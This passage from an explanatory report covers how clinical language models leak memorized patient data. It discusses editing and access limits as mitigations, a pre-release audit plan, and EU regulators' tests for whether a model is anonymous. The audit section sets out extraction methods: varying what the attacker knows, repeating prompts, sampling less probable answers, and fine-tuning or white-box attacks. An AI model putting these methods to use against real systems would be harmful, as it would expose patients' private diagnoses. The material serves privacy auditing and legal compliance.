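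However, this method removes only the details that the developer's own attack extracts. Ruzzetti and colleagues made one query per detail and mostly took the model's most probable answer, so an attacker who tries hundreds of times might still extract others. The developer also needs access to the training data. The researchers acknowledge that editing cannot remove secrets that depend on context, and a note can describe Halloran's porphyria in many ways without using the word. A dummy value might also reveal to an attacker that the document was in the training data.

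### Restricting access

A hospital can keep a model on its own computers, or offer it through a service that hides token probabilities and limits the number of queries. Any memorized training data stays in the weights. These measures make attacks harder for strangers who need thousands of attempts, but the family-practice attack used one query per patient and only the text of the reply. The billing employee may also already have an account.

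If a hospital does not release its model's weights, researchers elsewhere cannot inspect the model or adapt it to their own patients. But the hospital can tighten access later, which it could not do once other people had downloaded the weights.

### What a pre-release audit should vary

GRACE shows how a single test can mislead. An auditor who used only 200-token prompts would have found 7 leaked email addresses and might have approved the model. An attacker with just 50 tokens of the same text could still have extracted 313. The attacker who knows the most is not always the one who extracts the most, so an audit should try several levels of knowledge:

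- the patient's name alone
- the name with public facts
- appointment details
- a redacted copy of the note
- the original text before the private detail.

If the hospital plans to publish the weights, the auditor should also try white-box attacks and further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made ChatGPT reproduce training data that it normally did not output.

Nakka and colleagues more than doubled the share of email addresses they extracted from the original GPT-J by querying it repeatedly. Auditors should therefore repeat their prompts and use settings that allow less probable answers.

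Telling leaks from good guesses also requires similar people whose notes were not in the training data, as in the family-practice experiment. The hospital has to set these patients' notes aside before training, because it may be impossible to find a fair comparison group afterwards.

If an auditor tests 300 randomly chosen patients and finds no leaks, the true leak rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 270 people in the family-practice collection. A random sample could easily miss someone like Halloran, so the audit should deliberately include patients with rare diseases and patients with many notes.

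### When European regulators treat a model as anonymous

These tests also matter legally because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous information. A hospital can therefore share a model much more freely if it can show that the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance to national regulators, explained how to judge whether a model is anonymous in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

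According to the opinion, training on personal data does not always make a model personal data, but regulators should not assume that the model is anonymous either. Two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

Regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A model designed to give out personal data from its training cannot be anonymous, so an assistant fine-tuned to answer questions about the hospital's patients would not qualify.

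The EDPB does not set a maximum epsilon or an acceptable rate of extraction. It treats differential privacy as important evidence, but no single measure is conclusive. Regulators may expect less testing of an internal model than of a public one. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Developers should document their safeguards, who tested the model and what they found. If a regulator cannot confirm that the safeguards worked, it may conclude that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

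In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The EDPB applied this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, published in July 2026 and open for comment until 30 October. Once final, the guidelines will replace the 2014 guidance that Opinion 28/2024 partly relies on, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

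If regulators apply the same reasoning to models, an independent research institute might be able to treat a hospital's model as anonymous even though the hospital could not. The institute would need to have no realistic way of identifying the patients, and no likelihood of passing the model to someone who had one. A contractor acting for the hospital would have to judge whether the model is anonymous from the hospital's position.

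According to the draft, a hospital may also need to consider attackers much like the nephew and the billing employee, including rogue employees, relatives and neighbours. The draft warns against assuming that nobody would want to identify a patient. A contract that forbids attacks is not equivalent to a legal ban. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment over time, because new techniques and information can make identification easier.

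The family-practice model would probably fail this test, since appointment details were enough to reveal some patients' diagnoses. A model trained on de-identified notes with a strong guarantee for each patient would be much more likely to pass. But the risk must be insignificant for everyone in the training data, so a model would not count as anonymous if there were a realistic way to extract Halloran's diagnosis alone.
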